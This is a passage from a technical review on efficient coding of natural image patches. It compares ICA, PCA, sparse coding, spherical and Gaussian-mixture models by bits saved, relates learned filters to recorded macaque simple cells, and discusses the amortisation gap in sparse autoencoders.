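Lewicki and Olshausen, who added the volume of the posterior to the sparse coding objective, also used the resulting likelihood to compare codes in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (1999). They took 8 by 8 pixel patches from pictures that they had first whitened and low-pass filtered, as in the 1996 experiments.

| Basis | Estimated cost, bits per pixel |
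|---|---|
| Learned with their own rule | 4.69 |
| ICA | 4.80 |
| PCA | 5.43 |
| Fourier (waves) | 5.48 |
| Pixels | 5.79 |
| Learned, twice overcomplete | 6.28 |

The two complete bases with oriented functions did best, using 0.6 to 0.7 fewer bits per pixel than PCA. PCA did only slightly better than raw pixels. The Fourier basis did about as well as PCA, as one would expect because principal components resemble Fourier waves.

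The overcomplete basis did worse than no transformation at all. It has 128 coefficients for a patch of 64 pixels, and it probably scored poorly because specifying the additional coefficients took more bits than the gain in sparseness saved. The Gaussian approximation to the posterior may also account for part of the loss.

### What ICA adds to random whitening

Eichhorn and colleagues tried to settle how large ICA's advantage is. They used the colour photographs of natural scenes around Bristol on which earlier researchers had reported the largest advantage. They cut about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from these photographs and described each pixel by the logarithms of three cone responses. They also made grey versions of the same patches. They separated the average brightness of each patch from the rest, and repeated the analysis on ten independently drawn training and test sets.

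Their baseline was a whitening matrix with the free rotation V drawn at random, so any further saving must come from the choice of rotation. To make ICA perform as well as possible, they started from the FastICA solution and refined the rotation using the same family of distributions they used to estimate the entropies. The table gives the reduction in multi-information relative to the raw pixels, in bits per output.

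| Transformation | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 3.125 | 4.069 |
| Symmetric whitening (ZCA) | 3.151 | 4.129 |
| PCA | 3.161 | 4.132 |
| ICA | 3.202 | 4.204 |

ICA's gain over random whitening is 2.39% of the total bits ICA saves for grey patches and 3.20% for colour patches. ICA saves about 157 bits on a 49-pixel grey patch, and random whitening alone saves 153.

Such small patches confine every filter to a small area, which might hide an advantage of localised filters, so Eichhorn and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger patches. The total saving levelled off quickly, reaching about 90% of its limit with 7 by 7 patches, and the share due to ICA stayed near 3%. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, had made a similar comparison that included predictive coding and the Haar wavelet, a simple fixed basis of step functions, and found that ICA's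 advantage on grey images was consistently below 5%.

Log-loss on held-out patches gave much the same result. For grey patches it was 1.94 bits per output for random whitening, 1.90 for PCA and 1.85 for ICA. The differences are small partly because even randomly chosen filters give peaked outputs. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted each output with a density proportional to exp(−|u/s|^α), where α = 2 gives a Gaussian, α = 1 a Laplace distribution, and smaller values give sharper peaks and heavier tails. The average α was 1.01 for random whitening and 0.84 for ICA.

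These differences look much smaller than the gap in kurtosis that Bell and Sejnowski found between ICA and PCA. Kurtosis depends mostly on a few very large outputs, while entropy depends on the whole distribution. In the family that Eichhorn and colleagues used, reducing α from 1 to 0.5 raises the kurtosis from 3 to 22 but lowers the entropy by only about half a bit.

### A model with no preferred filters

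A still simpler model fitted the patches better than ICA did. Eichhorn and colleagues whitened each patch and assumed that the probability of the result y depends only on its length r, the square root of the sum of the squared outputs:

p(y) = p(r)/S(r)

S(r) is the surface area of a sphere of radius r in the same number of dimensions as y. This spherically symmetric model spreads the probability of each length evenly over all directions. In the model, r has a gamma distribution, whose two parameters were set from the mean and variance of the measured lengths. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so edge filters, waves and random mixtures all get exactly the same score.

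On colour patches, the spherical model lowered the log-loss by 0.276 bits per output relative to random whitening, while ICA lowered it by 0.164. On grey patches, the spherical model lowered it by 0.287 and ICA by 0.088. After whitening, the ICA model for colour patches has 10,440 parameters to fit, and the spherical model has two.

The likely explanation is contrast. Nearly all the outputs are small in a patch of clear sky, while many are large at once in a patch of sunlit leaves. Independent outputs cannot vary together in this way. With 48 independent Laplace outputs of variance 1, the length r would nearly always lie between 5 and 9, because large and small outputs average out. The spherical model can match whatever spread of lengths the photographs have. Its outputs must be dependent, because only a Gaussian distribution is both independent across outputs and unchanged by every rotation,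 as James Clerk Maxwell showed.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested directly whether the ICA outputs were independent. They shuffled each filter's outputs across patches, separately for each filter, which keeps the distribution of each output but destroys any dependence between outputs. They then converted both the shuffled and the original outputs to the random whitening basis. If the ICA outputs had been independent, shuffling would have made no difference.

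The entropy of the random-basis outputs was about 0.1 bits below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, which is the gap for a Laplace distribution. Shuffling the ICA outputs reduced the gap to 0.001 bits, because each random-basis output is a weighted sum of all the ICA outputs, and a sum of many independent variables is close to Gaussian. On real patches, the random-basis outputs stay heavy-tailed because large ICA outputs tend to occur in the same patches. *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent* (2007) reports a related experiment in which people had to predict missing pixels or missing coefficients.

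Orientation may still be useful even though a spherical model beats ICA, because a better model could use both contrast and filter shape. Eichhorn and colleagues report that, in preliminary work, combining oriented filters with divisive normalisation, which divides each response by the overall level of activity, improved on linear codes by about 10%. Normalisation alone came within 2% of the combination.

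### Reconstruction error at a fixed number of bits

When a code can keep only some of the information, the rate-distortion curve is a better test than multi-information, which doesn't measure which bits matter. The curve gives the reconstruction error for each number of bits. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded all the coefficients with the same step size, measured their entropy and rebuilt the patches from the rounded values, then repeated this for many step sizes. PCA was the most efficient, needing up to 1 bit per output less than ICA at the same error.

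The two correlated pixels show that the reason is the shape of the rounding errors. Rounding to steps of width δ gives each coefficient an average squared error of δ²/12. Principal components are at right angles and have length one, so the total squared error in the pixels is the same as in the coefficients, δ²/6. The basis functions of symmetric whitening, scaled to determinant 1, are longer and point in similar directions, so the same steps produce the same entropy but 2.3 times the squared error. Making the steps fine enough to match PCA's error adds 0.6 bits per pixel, which is all that decorrelation had saved.

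The rotation V has no effect on this error, so PCA and ICA did almost equally badly when Eichhorn and colleagues scaled their outputs to equal variance. Giving ICA's basis functions equal lengths helped considerably, but they were still not at right angles. Among linear codes with basis functions at right angles, only PCA removes all the covariance.

This result depends on using squared pixel error, which suits compressing photographs. Eichhorn and colleagues did not expect this measure to be a good guide to what matters in a biological visual system, where attention can change which parts of an image are relevant from moment to moment.

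### Why the studies disagree

The published advantages of ICA range from less than 5% to more than 100%, partly because studies use different denominators. In the 1999 scores, ICA uses 0.63 fewer bits than PCA, which is 12% of PCA's total of 5.43 bits but 64% of the 0.99 bits that ICA saves over raw pixels. Eichhorn and colleagues report 2 to 3% for the second kind of ratio.

Lewicki and Olshausen's 1999 comparison used pixels that had already been through a whitening filter, which removed most of the redundancy. PCA could save only 0.36 bits per pixel on these filtered patches, whereas whitening saves over 3 bits per pixel on unfiltered grey patches. Any ratio of ICA's gain to the gain from decorrelation is therefore much larger for filtered images. Eichhorn and colleagues raised this objection and added that it was unclear how Lewicki and Olshausen had arrived at their stated improvement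 of 15 to 20% over traditional bases.

Neither point explains why the absolute figures differ so much. ICA's lead over PCA was 0.63 bits per pixel in 1999 but only 0.05 bits when Eichhorn and colleagues measured log-loss on grey patches. An invertible filter could not create such a lead, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. The cause is not established. The low-pass filter, which leaves some directions with almost no variance, may have contributed, as may differences in how the two groups modelled the coefficients.

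Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported the largest advantages for ICA in 2001 and 2002, over 100% for colour images and about 20% for grey ones. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same data and could not reproduce either figure. They argued that the larger one was inconsistent with the kurtosis the earlier papers reported. A kurtosis below 20 implies that the coefficients have at most 0.52 bits less entropy than a Gaussian. Since decorrelation saves about 4 bits, ICA could add at most about 15%.

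Log-likelihoods also depend on how researchers prepare the data. *Inference and Mixture Modeling with the Elliptical Gamma Distribution* (2014) reports that they are sensitive to the amount of noise added to the pixels. The noise in its experiments had 0.2% of the pixels' variance. Noise matters because photographs have almost no variance in some directions. Halving a model's spread along one such direction adds a bit to the log-likelihood of every patch that still fits, and noise sets a lower limit on the spread. Log-likelihoods from different papers are therefore comparable only if the data were prepared the same way.

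Estimates of the total higher-order redundancy are even less certain. Zhaoping and coworkers used histograms of a few neighbouring pixels and put it at a fifth of the redundancy due to covariance. Chandler and Field compared distances between patches and got a much higher estimate. Eichhorn and colleagues point out in the 2009 version of their study that a fifth would be close to the 20% gain some researchers had found for ICA on grey images, which would mean that oriented filters remove nearly all the redundancy left after decorrelation. With a gain of 2 to 3%, ICA removes only a small part of it on either estimate.

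### Mixtures of Gaussians

Later patch models capture much of the structure that ICA misses. In 2011 Zoran and Weiss, in *From Learning Models of Natural Image Patches to Whole Image Restoration*, modelled 8 by 8 patches with a mixture of 200 Gaussians, each with its own covariance matrix. Generating a patch means picking one of the Gaussians at random and then drawing from it. Each Gaussian amounts to a separate PCA for one class of patches, and the choice of class makes the model nonlinear. For comparison, Zoran and Weiss gave the coefficients of PCA and ICA the same kind of peaked distribution, so the PCA and ICA models differ only in the rotation.

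Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012) collected these scores in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* and added a model of their own. They used patches from the Berkeley collection of 300 natural images, with the average brightness removed. They reported log-likelihood in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), where higher is better.

| Model | Log-likelihood per patch, nats | Saving over independent pixels, bits |
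|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 78.3 | 0 |
| PCA | 114.2 | 52 |
| ICA | 115.9 | 54 |
| Mixture of 200 Gaussians | 167.2 | 128 |
| Two-layer mixture | 169.3 | 131 |

ICA saves 2.5 bits per patch more than PCA, or 4.5% of its total saving, close to what Eichhorn and colleagues found on other photographs. The mixture saves a further 74 bits. In the two-layer model of Tang and colleagues, groups of Gaussians share most of their parameters. An equivalent mixture without this sharing, trained from a random start, reached only 164.9 nats, so the two-layer model's small gain seems to come from reduced overfitting.

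Zoran and Weiss, in *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, varied the number of Gaussians to find where the mixture's advantage comes from. Two Gaussians were enough to beat ICA. Their covariance matrices had nearly the same eigenvectors, the familiar waves, and their eigenvalues differed mostly by a constant factor, so one Gaussian described low-contrast patches and the other high-contrast patches. Adding more Gaussians, up to about ten, mainly added more levels of contrast. This agrees with the success of the spherical model, because that model also gains from letting all the outputs grow and shrink together.

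Beyond that point, some Gaussians in the mixture described textures of a particular scale and orientation. Rarer ones described boundaries, with waves on only one side of an edge that crossed the patch, and the edge's angle and position varied between Gaussians. Zoran and Weiss reproduced these patterns with a simple model in which one textured surface partly covers another. Oriented structure does save bits beyond contrast, but the saving comes from choosing among many covariance matrices, which no single set of linear filters can do.

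In the same comparison, Zoran and Weiss estimated the likelihood of a twice overcomplete sparse coding model, using a sampling method they had tested on ICA, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The overcomplete model still scored slightly worse than the complete one, so the Gaussian approximation alone does not explain the 1999 ranking, although it may explain the size of the gap. Zoran and Weiss also added noise to test patches and removed it with each model, and the models with higher likelihood tended to restore the patches better.

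Gaussian mixtures are still a standard baseline in image restoration. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) compares the 2011 method with patch models based on neural networks, and notes that patch models can learn from very small datasets because every image contains many patches. The Berkeley patches are also now a general test for density models. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses a version with 63 dimensions and a million samples, alongside data from particle physics and power grids. Such research compares nonlinear models with each other, and ICA's likelihoods are no longer competitive.

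### Is redundancy reduction what oriented cells are for?

Eichhorn and colleagues argued that if simple cells are oriented because this reduces redundancy, oriented filters should reduce it substantially more than other filters do. The gain is only 2 to 3%, and a model that ignores filter shape fits better, so they concluded that redundancy reduction is unlikely to be the main reason for orientation selectivity. In their 2008 preprint, they stated that linear redundancy reduction cannot explain oriented receptive fields. In the more cautious 2009 version, they allowed that higher-order correlations may be significant and concluded that orientation selectivity contributes little to reducing redundancy within linear models of simple cells.

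The 2 to 3% figure may not be the relevant one for the cortex. If the centre-surround cells that feed the cortex have already decorrelated the signal, the 3 bits per pixel saved by whitening are not part of the cortex's task, and oriented filters account for a larger share of what is left. The comparison with the spherical model avoids this problem because both models start from whitened patches. In that comparison, on grey images, adjusting for contrast saves about three times as many bits as choosing oriented filters.

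Another reply is that the cortex is optimized for sparseness, not for short codes. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* treats sparseness as a separate measure of efficiency, suited to places like the cortex that have many neurons to spare. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) gives two reasons for sparseness that do not depend on redundancy. Spikes use a disproportionate share of a neuron's energy, so keeping most cells silent saves energy, and networks store associations between patterns best with sparse codes. These arguments favour sparse codes in general, but to explain orientation, one would also have to know how much energy oriented filters save, or how much storage capacity they add, compared with random whitening filters, whose outputs are already fairly sparse.

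Bits may also be the wrong measure of what a visual system needs, because photographs contain far more fine detail than anyone uses to recognise a scene. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied neural networks that learn to generate images by removing noise in small steps. In these models, perceptual detail made up most of an image's information and was lost within the first few steps of adding noise. A code could therefore save bits by describing texture precisely without making objects any easier to identify. Tang and colleagues also caution that a better density model does not necessarily learn features that are better for telling things apart.

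Oriented filters might be valuable because they help later stages of vision. Eichhorn and colleagues note that many programs for finding edges, dividing images into regions and classifying textures begin with oriented filters, though it is usually unclear how much that choice matters. They propose replacing pixel error with the error in estimating a quantity an animal needs, such as the three-dimensional shape of an object.

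*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) bears on the related question of whether efficient coding can produce features that matter to later stages. It describes a deep network that learned layer by layer from 10,000 photographs, using the leading eigenvectors of each layer's input as weights. The learned features were related to people's perceptual judgements. Since each layer's learning step is a form of PCA, useful features can arise without a search for independent or sparse outputs. However, one of the main tests compared the network with an untrained one, so that test does not measure what oriented filters in particular contribute.

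## Resemblance to simple cells in the visual cortex

Many patterns are localised, oriented and bandpass, so sharing these properties with simple cells is weak evidence that a model explains the cells. A stricter test compares model units with recorded cells, usually on bandwidth (the range of spatial frequencies a unit responds to), aspect ratio (length divided by width) and preferred frequency.

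### Gabor fits

Researchers often obtain these numbers by fitting a Gabor function to each receptive field. With x running across the stripes and y along them, the function is

h(x, y) = K · exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

K is the height, f the frequency of the stripes and φ their phase. The Gaussian window has width σₓ and length σᵧ, so its aspect ratio is σᵧ/σₓ. A fitting program searches for the position, angle and other parameters that minimize the squared error.

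The bandwidth depends on nₓ = σₓf, the number of cycles within one standard deviation of the window. The function's amplitude spectrum is approximately a Gaussian centred on f, and it falls to half its height at f(1 ± 0.187/nₓ). The bandwidth in octaves is therefore

log₂[(nₓ + 0.187)/(nₓ − 0.187)]

This gives 1.1 octaves for nₓ = 0.5 and 1.5 octaves for nₓ = 0.4, so a field with more stripes has a narrower bandwidth. If nₓ is below about 0.19, the spectrum never falls to half its peak on the low-frequency side. Such a field looks like a blob and responds to broad areas of light.

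The table compares average values for two sparse coding models with typical values for simple cells. The last column follows from the formula.

| | Bandwidth, octaves | Aspect ratio | nₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999 | 1.8 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Simple cells | about 1.5 | about 2 | 0.39 |

Olshausen and Field called their values reasonably similar to those of simple cells. The average bandwidth is higher than that of the cells in one model and lower in the other, and both models learned patterns that are shorter relative to their width than those of the cells. The 1996 values also varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both bandwidth and aspect ratio.

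### ICA filters and recorded cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared whole distributions of the properties of ICA filters, rather than basis functions, with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. They photographed 4,212 scenes with a calibrated digital camera, took the logarithm of the intensities and ran FastICA many times. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive pictures.

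A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the ICA filters and simple cells in the distributions of bandwidth, orientation tuning, length and aspect ratio. The test was lenient, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread of the ICA results across sets of pictures as their margin of error. They defended this by arguing that the spread reflects real differences between environments. For example, pictures of a waterside with grass and reeds gave rather different filters from pictures taken inside a wood.

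Two of the matches also depend on assumptions. The camera's pixels do not correspond to a known distance on the monkey's retina, so van Hateren and van der Schaaf rescaled the ICA lengths to fit and compared only the shapes of the distributions. To calculate the cells' aspect ratios, they assumed a receptive field is about three times as wide as its central stripe. If it were twice as wide, the cells' aspect ratios would be 1.5 times as large.

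The ICA filters' preferred spatial frequencies did not match those of simple cells under any rescaling. Like Bell and Sejnowski's, the filters clustered near the highest frequency the pixel grid allows, whereas the preferred frequencies of simple cells vary much more. The grid also affected orientation. ICA still produced an excess of horizontal and vertical filters after van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle to remove any preferred direction from the scenes.

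### Baddeley's objection

Roland Baddeley's 1996 objection to maximising kurtosis is relevant to this mismatch. He argued that filters give peaked outputs on photographs largely because contrast varies from place to place, so high kurtosis need not indicate interesting structure. Of the filters he tested, the one with the highest kurtosis took the difference between two neighbouring pixels. No simple cell is known to work at so fine a scale relative to its input, and this filter also had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

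Bell and Sejnowski partly conceded the point about scale, but replied that the cortex samples images very differently from a program that cuts out patches at random, because the eyes move actively and neighbouring cells view neighbouring places. A model with these features might learn different filters, but they did not test one.

The objection is convincing about the filters' scale but less so about their shape. When van Hateren and van der Schaaf removed fine detail by keeping only the leading 160, 80 or 40 principal components of their patches, the filters became coarser, but the distributions of their other properties stayed similar. The finest detail left in the data therefore sets the scale of ICA filters, and the experimenter controls that detail through preprocessing.

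Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought that adding time to the analysis was the most likely remedy. In a preliminary analysis of video, ICA produced many filters that preferred low spatial frequencies and were associated with fast movement.

### Shapes missing from the early models

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) compared receptive-field shapes in two dimensions. Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of gratings and measured how strongly each cell's firing correlated with the appearance of each grating. Adding up the gratings, weighted by these correlations, gives an estimate of the receptive field. Because a tiny eye movement can blur the estimate, he discarded 37 of 107 measurements, leaving 70 cells.

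Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each cell's receptive field and plotted nₓ against nᵧ = σᵧf, the length of the window in cycles. Size, position, orientation and phase do not affect these two numbers, so the plot compares shape alone. Blobs lie near the origin, and fields with several long stripes lie far from it. The cells fell roughly along a single curve that started near the origin.

He then plotted ICA filters supplied by van Hateren's group and receptive fields from Olshausen's sparse coding model. The ICA filters formed a tight cluster, so they were nearly copies of one shape at different sizes, positions and angles. The sparse coding fields varied more. Both sets had more stripes than the cells' receptive fields, and neither contained many blob-shaped fields, which are common in macaque cortex.

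This seems to contradict the match in bandwidth from 1998, since bandwidth depends on nₓ. One possible reason is that a blob has no bandwidth in octaves, so a bandwidth histogram can omit the cells that the models lack. The samples of cells may also differ, since the typical values in the table, 1.5 octaves and an aspect ratio of 2, put a cell about 0.87 from the origin of Ringach's plot, but the median distance among his cells was 0.43.

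Ringach thought it was too early to reject either theory. The predicted shapes depend on the preprocessing, the choice of pictures and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. He published his data as a benchmark for later models.

### Penalising the number of active units

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the missing shapes to the sparseness penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalties grow with the size of each coefficient. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every coefficient that is not zero:

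E = ½|x − As|² + θ · (number of active units)

In the earlier example with two pixels and the basis functions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, a penalty of 0.1 on absolute values gave the patch (1, 0.5) the code (0.441, 0, 0.649). With a penalty of 0.1 per active unit instead, the best code uses only the third function, with a coefficient of 1.061. Half the squared error is then 0.0625, and adding the penalty gives a total of 0.1625. Using the first and third functions reconstructs the patch exactly, but the penalty for two active units is 0.2. The penalty per active unit does not shrink the coefficient, because it does not depend on the coefficient's size.

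Finding the best set of active units is a combinatorial problem, so Rehn and Sommer used a network that solves it approximately. They trained it on whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and trained a version of Olshausen and Field's model for comparison. The new network learned blobs, edges and receptive fields with many stripes. In a plot like Ringach's, its 447 fitted units covered a similar region to 146 recorded cells, while the older model's 302 units were mostly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer suggest that units become more specialised because each helps to describe only a small, tightly selected set of patches.

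For each model, they tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields best matched the recordings. The comparison is fair because both models were tuned this way, but the new network's close match is partly a fit to the data. Such variety can also come from making the code ten times overcomplete, as Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland did. They obtained blobs, ridges and gratings, but did not compare these shapes with recordings.

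Neither approach explained how a brain could learn the code, because the learning rules require each connection to have information about the receptive fields of many other cells. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network that avoids this. Its 1,536 units communicate by spikes, and three rules use only information available at each connection or cell:

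- Connections from the image follow Oja's version of Hebb's rule.
- Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than their target rate would predict.
- A unit's firing threshold rises when it fires too often and falls when it fires too rarely.

An average patch produced about 75 spikes in the whole network. When firing is this sparse and nearly uncorrelated, the local rule for the image connections approximates the rule based on the residual in ordinary sparse coding. The learned fields included small blobs, Gabor-like patterns and long edges, and they covered the whole region that the macaque cells occupied in the plot of nₓ against nᵧ.

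That comparison covered 299 model fields and the 116 of 250 recorded fields for which the Gabor fit converged. The excluded cells may have receptive fields with shapes that neither the fit nor the model captures. The model fields span the region, which shows that the model can produce each shape but not that it produces them in the right proportions.

### Many objectives, similar filters

A good match would be strong evidence for sparse coding if other objectives gave different filters. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, argue that many do not. On whitened patches, linear Hebbian learning favours no direction, because its average weight change, Cw, is then w itself. A nonlinear Hebbian rule passes the output through a curved function g, and the average change becomes

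⟨x g(w · x)⟩

A nonlinear Hebbian rule changes a unit's weights w in proportion to x g(wᵀx), where x is the input patch. With g(u) = u³, the average of this update is the main term in a step of FastICA. Brito and Gerstner show that sparse coding, ICA and several models of how synapses change can all take this form. On natural images, the shapes of the learned receptive fields depended strongly on the image statistics and preprocessing, but only modestly on the choice of g. Localised fields emerged even without an overcomplete code or sparse activity.

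Other objectives lead to similar results. Rehn and Sommer list codes that tolerate shifts and changes of size, and codes that extract slowly changing features from films. The networks that Ricci and colleagues examined learned similar filters while training to classify photographs. Since PCA filters do not resemble simple cells, the resemblance is evidence that the cortex adapts to regularities beyond covariance, but it does not favor any one of these objectives. The detailed shapes of the filters could in principle distinguish between the objectives, but they also depend on preprocessing, which no theory of the cortex yet specifies.

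Efficient coding can also be tested without comparing filter shapes. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, asked how a population with a fixed number of noisy cells and a fixed total firing rate should divide its resources to transmit the most information. Let p(s) be the probability of a stimulus value s, such as a spatial frequency. The density of cells should be proportional to p(s), the width of their tuning to 1/p(s), and their peak firing rate should be the same for all s. If one value is twice as common as another, it should have twice as many cells near it, each with tuning half as wide.

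Ganguli and Simoncelli estimated the frequency distribution from large collections of photographs and tested the prediction on 538 cells from macaque V1. The prediction accounted for 47.7% of the variance in tuning width, nearly as much as the best-fitting power law, which had two more free parameters. The alternative assumption, that cells are optimised for telling stimuli apart, fit the data much less well, so the test can distinguish the two objectives. But it takes the cells' tuning to frequency or orientation as given and does not explain why the cells are oriented.

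### Simple cells are nonlinear

All these comparisons treat a receptive field as a fixed set of weights, which only approximates a real cell. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf acknowledged that their model ignores adaptation to contrast, the scaling of responses by overall activity, and nonlinear effects in orientation tuning. They saw the linear model as a starting point for gradual refinement, a strategy that had worked for the retina.

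A cell's weights can change with the pictures used to measure them. *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (2009) compared the fields of the same cells under two sets of stimuli with equal means and covariances but different features. A purely linear cell would show the same field under both, but the measured fields differed. Ringach's gratings and the small spots of light used in earlier studies of cats may therefore produce different measured fields for the same cell. Ringach suggested that spots make a field look smaller because weak responses at its edges do not reach the cell's firing threshold.

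Sparse coding has an advantage over ICA here, since its inference is nonlinear and one can map its units as one maps a cell. Ringach showed what such mapping finds when the stimuli are weak. For a smooth penalty such as log(1 + s²), the pull on a coefficient near zero is proportional to its size, so the network behaves almost linearly, with filters given by the rows of

(AᵀA + κI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where κ depends on the curvature of the penalty at zero. These filters had a correlation of 0.89 with the fields that Olshausen had obtained by simulating the mapping. In the two-pixel example with κ = 0.1, the filter for the basis function (1, 0) is (0.69, −0.22). The unit subtracts the second pixel because another basis function, (1, 1)/√2, competes to describe any light that falls on both.

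Mapping receptive fields with weak stimuli reveals little of the nonlinearity that distinguishes sparse coding from a bank of filters. A direct test of that nonlinearity would compare the model's responses to strong, complex images with those of cells. Olshausen and Field also left direction selectivity in simple cells, and the highly nonlinear responses of cells at later stages of visual processing, for future models to explain.

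## Nonlinear latent variables and when they can be recovered

Sparse coding infers its coefficients nonlinearly but reconstructs each image patch as a linear sum of basis functions. Other models put the nonlinearity elsewhere, which affects how easily a person can interpret the latent variables and whether the data determine them.

### Nonlinear encoders and nonlinear decoders

An encoder turns a patch into latent variables, and a decoder turns the latent variables back into a patch. In sparse coding, the decoder is the sum x = As, and the encoder is the optimisation that runs separately for each patch.

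A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the linear decoder but replaces the optimisation with a single pass through a small network:

s = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and the offsets b act as thresholds. Training adjusts W, b and A together to minimize much the same objective as sparse coding. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to the internal activity of other neural networks, such as language models, but the same mathematics applies to pixels.

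A variational autoencoder (VAE) usually has a neural network on both sides, so the decoder is a nonlinear function, x = f(s) plus noise. For each latent variable the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a Gaussian range of plausible values. Training draws s from these ranges and minimises the average of

|x − f(s)|² + β · Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The second term measures how far each Gaussian lies from the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero when the two match and grows as σ shrinks below 1, so it penalizes precise latent variables. The encoder directly predicts the kind of Gaussian that Lewicki and Olshausen had to fit to each patch.

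In a linear decoder, a single image, the basis function, shows the effect of each latent variable. In a nonlinear decoder, that effect can depend on the variable's current value and on the other latent variables. Suppose one latent variable sets the position of a bright bar in a row of pixels. Raising it from 3 to 4 darkens pixel 3 and brightens pixel 4, while raising it from 10 to 11 darkens pixel 10 and brightens pixel 11. The code is compact, since a linear model would need a basis function for every position, but no single image shows what the variable does. One can draw its effect only for small changes around a particular patch.

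### The gap between one pass and full inference

SAEs avoid this difficulty because their decoders are linear, but their one-pass encoders introduce other errors. Statisticians call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes the amortisation gap, because training spreads (amortises) the computation needed for inference over all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input.

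Three basis functions in a space of two pixels show why a single pass can fail. Let them point in directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If coefficients can't be negative and at most two are active, every patch has exactly one code. A one-pass unit for the first coefficient computes w·x and then applies ReLU. It should return 1 for the patches a₁, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₃, which requires w·a₁ = 1 and w·a₂ = w·a₃ = 0. This is impossible because the three functions add up to zero, so w·a₁ would also be 0. An offset doesn't help, because the output has to stay proportional to the coefficient. For example, the filter (1, 0.58) gives the right answer for a₁ + a₂ but returns 0 for a₁ + a₃, while sparse coding gets both right.

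O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved the general result. Their proof considers N basis functions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M and at least two functions can be active at once. Before the ReLU, the responses of the N units to the N basis functions form an N by N table. Its rank is at most M, because every response passes through the M dimensions of the input. For the codes of single functions and pairs to be correct, every entry off the diagonal must be zero, as in the example. The table would then have rank N, which is larger than M, so the units cannot produce all the correct codes.

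The theorem rules out a one-pass encoder that is exactly right for every sparse code. A one-pass encoder can still be right for most codes that occur in practice, and the theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap between sparse coding and the SAE on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 measurements and 3 active sources at a time. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each true latent variable and its best match among the learned ones. When the methods also had to learn the basis functions, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. But on the activity of the language model GPT-2, sparse coding's units were no easier to interpret than the SAE's, which they attributed to poor tuning.

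*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao, Olshausen and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger impossibility result for latent variables that are either on or off and are observed through Gaussian noise. If two basis functions overlap without being parallel, no function of a single weighted sum of the input gives the exact probability that the first one's latent variable is on.

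Their example is a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain, so it makes the sprinkler less likely even though the sprinkler doesn't wet the roof. This is called explaining away. In the model, once the evidence for or against rain is overwhelming, a little more water on the roof changes nothing, and the probability of the sprinkler depends on the lawn alone. A fixed weighted sum of the two observations would give the roof the same relative weight in every case.

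Iterative inference handles this through interactions between overlapping basis functions, as in Olshausen and Field's inner loop. When Vafaii and colleagues removed these interactions from their iterative model, it recovered the true basis functions less well, and the drop was larger when the basis functions overlapped more.

Full inference takes a lot of computation, however. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks basis functions one at a time and refits the coefficients. For an ordinary SAE, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster. In a design that needs less computation, whose basis functions each use only seven input dimensions, the active units from the two methods overlapped by about 82%. Refitting the coefficients in that design lowered the relative error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much computation.

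### Wrong basis functions

Better inference helps only if the basis functions are right. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to separate the problem of inference from that of finding the right basis functions. They trained on some combinations of active latent variables and tested on withheld combinations. Given the true basis functions, iterative inference succeeded for every number of latent variables they tried, up to 10,000, and a classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations.

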